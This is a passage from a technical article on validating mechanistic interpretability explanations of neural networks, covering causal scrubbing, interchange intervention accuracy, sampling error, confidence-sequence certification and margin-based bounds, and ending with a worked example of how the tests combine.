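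Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. The researchers had a detailed account of two groups of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Tested separately, their accounts of the two groups recovered 88 and 84 per cent of the performance, but together they recovered only 72 per cent. The combined test mixed up to 51 inputs in a single run. The researchers also tested the standard explanation of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. The simple version recovered 35 per cent of the performance. Allowing information to flow along several more paths raised this to 86 per cent.

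The average loss misses independent noise in how a network realises a concept. Scrubbing $h$ in the noisy network replaces it with the $h$ of another input with the same $X$. This changes 27 per cent of the outputs, but the swap corrects as many answers as it spoils. The sign is still right 84.1 per cent of the time, so the hypothesis recovers 100 per cent of the performance. The average loss does detect variation that the rest of the network relies on. In the network whose noise terms cancel, scrubbing one of them independently of the other lowers accuracy from 100 to 76 per cent.

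*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (2023) describes this kind of cancellation in artificial computations with a known mechanism. Scrubbing worked well on a graph that adds four digits in a fixed order. The correct order had zero loss, and the loss grew as the proposed order differed more from it. But scrubbing accepted some false hypotheses when improvements on some inputs offset errors on others. This happened mainly when the computation being explained was imperfect, as a network with noisy concepts usually is.

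Comparing outputs input by input would remove the cancellation in the noisy network. Another suggestion in the discussion of *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* is to find the set of permitted swaps that does the most damage. A defender of the average replied that random interference may not need explaining if the aim is to understand why a model performs well overall. That is reasonable for a claim about average performance, but exact realisation has to hold for every input.

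Other false hypotheses pass for different reasons. Scrubbing can't separate two features that always occur together in the data. A hypothesis that assigns every input its own value also gets a perfect score, because it permits no replacements. Scrubbing can also overrate a hypothesis that leaves out a component whose only effect on the tested inputs is to suppress the right answer.

Redwood Research also acknowledged an inconsistency that matters for probabilistic realisation. The procedure permits a swap only if the high-level values are exactly equal, yet the researchers were willing to accept hypotheses that recovered less than 100 per cent. They tried a generalised version in which the hypothesis assigns a probability to each swap, but several conceptual problems remained, such as how to combine two hypotheses.

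A few months after causal scrubbing was published, Buck Shlegeris, one of its developers, wrote of its scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." They are hard to interpret because a recovery of 72 per cent could come from a missing path, a wrong concept or a noisy concept. Shlegeris later called the metric the most reasonable one available and said its main result was negative, since explanations that had looked good scored poorly. These scores helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. Other researchers have since used scrubbing with some success on very small models. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) replaces the single score with separate tests of three claims about a circuit: that it preserves the model's behaviour, that the behaviour is localised in it, and that it has no unnecessary parts.

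### Sampling error in the score

An IIA is an estimate from a sample of swaps. With an observed IIA of 0.841 on 1,000 independent pairs, the 95 per cent margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.841 \times 0.159}{1000}} \approx 0.023.$$

Pairs that share inputs are not independent. Suppose a researcher takes 32 inputs and runs all 992 ordered pairs of different inputs. In the noisy network, a swap succeeds whenever the source's activation has the right sign, so each source either succeeds in all 31 bases or fails in all of them. The experiment therefore has only 32 independent observations, and the margin is about 0.13, more than five times what the formula gives for 992 independent pairs. Researchers can avoid the problem by using each input once, or they can reuse inputs and estimate the margin by repeatedly resampling whole inputs, together with all their swaps.

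Searching for an alignment also introduces error, because the best score found tends to be too high. Suppose a researcher tests 100 useless alignments on a task with two answers, using 100 independent pairs for each. Each alignment has a true IIA of 0.5, but the best observed score will be about 0.62 on average. One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability among the candidates. With 100 candidates, the margin on an IIA of 0.841 from 1,000 pairs grows from 0.023 to 0.040. Distributed alignment search covers a continuous range of rotations, so there is no fixed number of candidates to correct for, and the researcher has to score the chosen rotation on new inputs instead.

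### Certifying a score during testing

Researchers often check the score as results come in and stop when it looks convincing. This makes an ordinary confidence interval invalid, because each extra check is another chance for the score to look convincing by luck. Certified Interventional Fidelity (CIF), which Asiaee proposed for this problem, uses confidence sequences instead. A 95 per cent confidence sequence gives an interval after each test, and the probability that all of these intervals contain the true value is at least 0.95. The researcher can therefore stop at any time and still have a valid interval.

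CIF certifies the average of a score between 0 and 1 over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. The score may be IIA, or the share of a model's normal behaviour that an intervention restores. The simplest version has this margin after $n$ tests:

$$b_n=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}},\qquad \delta_n=\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2n^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the total permitted error probability, 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence, and $\delta_n$ is the share allotted to the $n$th check, with all the shares adding up to $\delta$. After 1,000 tests, the margin is 0.095, about four times the ordinary margin of 0.023.

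A second version gives much narrower intervals when the results vary little. For each possible true average $m$, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the average is not $m$. If $m$ is correct, the bets are fair, and the probability of ever reaching $1/\delta$ units is at most $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the method rules out any value of $m$ for which the gambler has reached 20 units.

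For example, suppose every swap succeeds and the researcher wants to rule out a failure rate of 10 per cent. Under the betting limit that Asiaee uses, each success multiplies the gambler's money by at most 1.05, so the gambler needs at least 62 successes to reach 20 units. In the experiments, certifying an IIA of at least 0.90 for a network compared with itself took 64 tests.

Those experiments used a network that classifies handwritten digits, with smaller versions of the same network as the high-level models. Each intervention swapped every retained neuron between two images with probability 0.1. These are the numbers of tests needed for high-level models that kept 256 of 512 neurons, with the full network for comparison:

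| High-level model | Estimated IIA | To certify 0.90, simple / betting | To certify 0.95, simple / betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the neurons that vary most | 0.990 | 1,141 / 64 | 6,888 / 252 |
| Replaces removed neurons with combinations of others | 0.984 | 1,219 / 93 | 9,849 / 342 |
| Full network | 1.000 | 889 / 64 | 4,172 / 125 |

When the probability of swapping each neuron rose to 0.5, the IIA in the first row fell from 0.990 to 0.689, and no reduced network could be certified at 0.90. On GPT-2 small, Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads for indirect object identification. Restoring these heads' normal activations on a corrupted prompt recovered 96 to 97 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. After 2,000 tests, the margin was about 0.070 with the simple method and 0.005 with the betting method.

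CIF also lets a researcher test more of the interventions that seem likely to fail. The researcher draws most interventions from the original distribution and the rest from one aimed at failures, then weights each result by the intervention's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the mixture. If a kind of swap makes up 1 per cent of the original distribution but 30.7 per cent of the tests, each such result has a weight of about 0.033. The weighted average still estimates the IIA under the original distribution.

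In a comparison over five runs, this targeted sampling needed more tests than random sampling. Showing that an IIA was below 0.70 took a median of 88 tests with random sampling and 118 with a sampler that learned from earlier failures. Showing that another IIA was at least 0.90 took a median of 1,217 tests with random sampling and 3,800 with the targeted sampler. Targeted sampling may still be useful for collecting failures to study.

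Asiaee also checked the intervals in 500 simulated evaluations per setting, including some in which the result was checked after every ten tests and testing stopped at the first opportunity. The betting intervals contained the true value in 93 to 100 per cent of evaluations, never less often than their stated confidence level. The method assumes that each test uses a newly drawn input, so it does not apply directly when the tests use all pairs from a small set. It also certifies only the score, so a flexible map that computes the algorithm itself could be certified as scoring very well.

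### A bound from output margins

A language model or classifier produces a logit, a numerical score, for each possible answer and chooses the highest. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, uses the gap between the two highest logits to bound how often a network and a high-level model disagree. This gap is called the margin. If no logit differs between the two models by more than $\varepsilon$, the gap can shrink by at most $2\varepsilon$, so a network's answer with a larger margin must also be the high-level model's answer. It follows that

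$$\mathrm{IIA}\;\ge\;1-M(2\varepsilon)-\frac{D_2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

$M(2\varepsilon)$ is the share of interventions after which the network's margin is at most $2\varepsilon$. $D_2$ is the average squared difference between the two models' logits, summed over answers. The inequality holds for every positive $\varepsilon$, so the researcher can choose the one that gives the best bound.

Suppose $D_2$ is 0.04 and 5 per cent of interventions leave a margin of 2 or less. With $\varepsilon = 1$, IIA is at least $1 - 0.05 - 0.04 = 0.91$. If 2 per cent leave a margin of 1 or less, choosing $\varepsilon = 0.5$ gives a weaker lower bound of $1 - 0.02 - 0.16 = 0.82$.

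The bound can be very loose for noisy concepts. If the noisy network has logits $h/2$ and $-h/2$, and the high-level model has logits $X/2$ and $-X/2$, $D_2$ is 0.5 and no choice of $\varepsilon$ gives a bound above zero, although IIA is 0.841. If $X$ is $+5$ or $-5$ instead, almost every swap succeeds, but the best bound is about 0.77. Most of the looseness comes from using an average squared error to limit the number of large errors. Counting the swaps in which a logit differs by more than $\varepsilon$ raises the bound to about 0.98.

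Measuring $D_2$ and the margins directly requires the same interventions as measuring IIA, so the researcher might as well measure IIA. Asiaee measured IIA directly, with 2,000 swaps for each reduced network. On one image classifier, IIA fell from 0.858 with three quarters of the units kept to 0.483 with one quarter. The bound is more useful when existing data provide a reliable estimate of $D_2$, and the margins help to separate near-ties from clear disagreements. The bound also requires a high-level model that predicts logits, and most models built from named concepts do not predict logits.

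### Applying the tests to one hypothesis

The network that compares two noisy concepts is an example of how these tests work together. The hypothesis is that the network computes $X_1$ and $X_2$, outputs whether they agree, and stores $X_2$ in one particular activation. Suppose the researcher chose this activation from 20 candidates and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The rates below are calculated rather than measured.

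1. **Score the chosen activation on new inputs.** With 1,000 independent swaps, IIA is about 0.733, with a margin of 0.027. The best of 20 useless activations would typically score about 0.53, so this result rules out selection as the explanation. If the researcher intends to stop early, a confidence sequence should replace the ordinary margin.
2. **Swap between inputs with different values of $X_2$.** The high-level answer should change every time, and the network's answer changes in 73.3 per cent of swaps. This rules out an activation that the network ignores, for which the rate would be zero.
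3. **Swap between inputs with the same value.** The answer should never change, but it does in 26.7 per cent of swaps, which rules out exact realisation. If there had been no changes in about 600 swaps, the betting method would have certified a rate below 1 per cent. The researcher would then try two sources with the same value in a third input.
4. **Repeat the same-value swaps with matched sources.** The researcher chooses sources whose other activation resembles the base's. The rate stays at 26.7 per cent because the two noise terms are independent. A mismatch between those activations is therefore not the cause. In a trained network, this is also the point to check whether the swapped activations are unnatural.
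5. **Scrub both activations.** Average accuracy stays at 73.3 per cent, which rules out a dependence on correlations that the hypothesis omits, at least on these inputs. About 39 per cent of individual answers change, so the average is hiding independent noise.
6. **Try to recover $X_2$ from the activation.** No classifier can do this perfectly here, which rules out a pure within-value difference and leaves overlap. If a classifier had succeeded, the researcher could have looked for a finer concept or a better basis. Failures confined to recognisable inputs would instead have called for the bucketing method.
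7. **Run the whole search on a network with random weights.** A score near 0.5 would rule out an alignment that does the comparison itself, which none of the earlier steps can detect.
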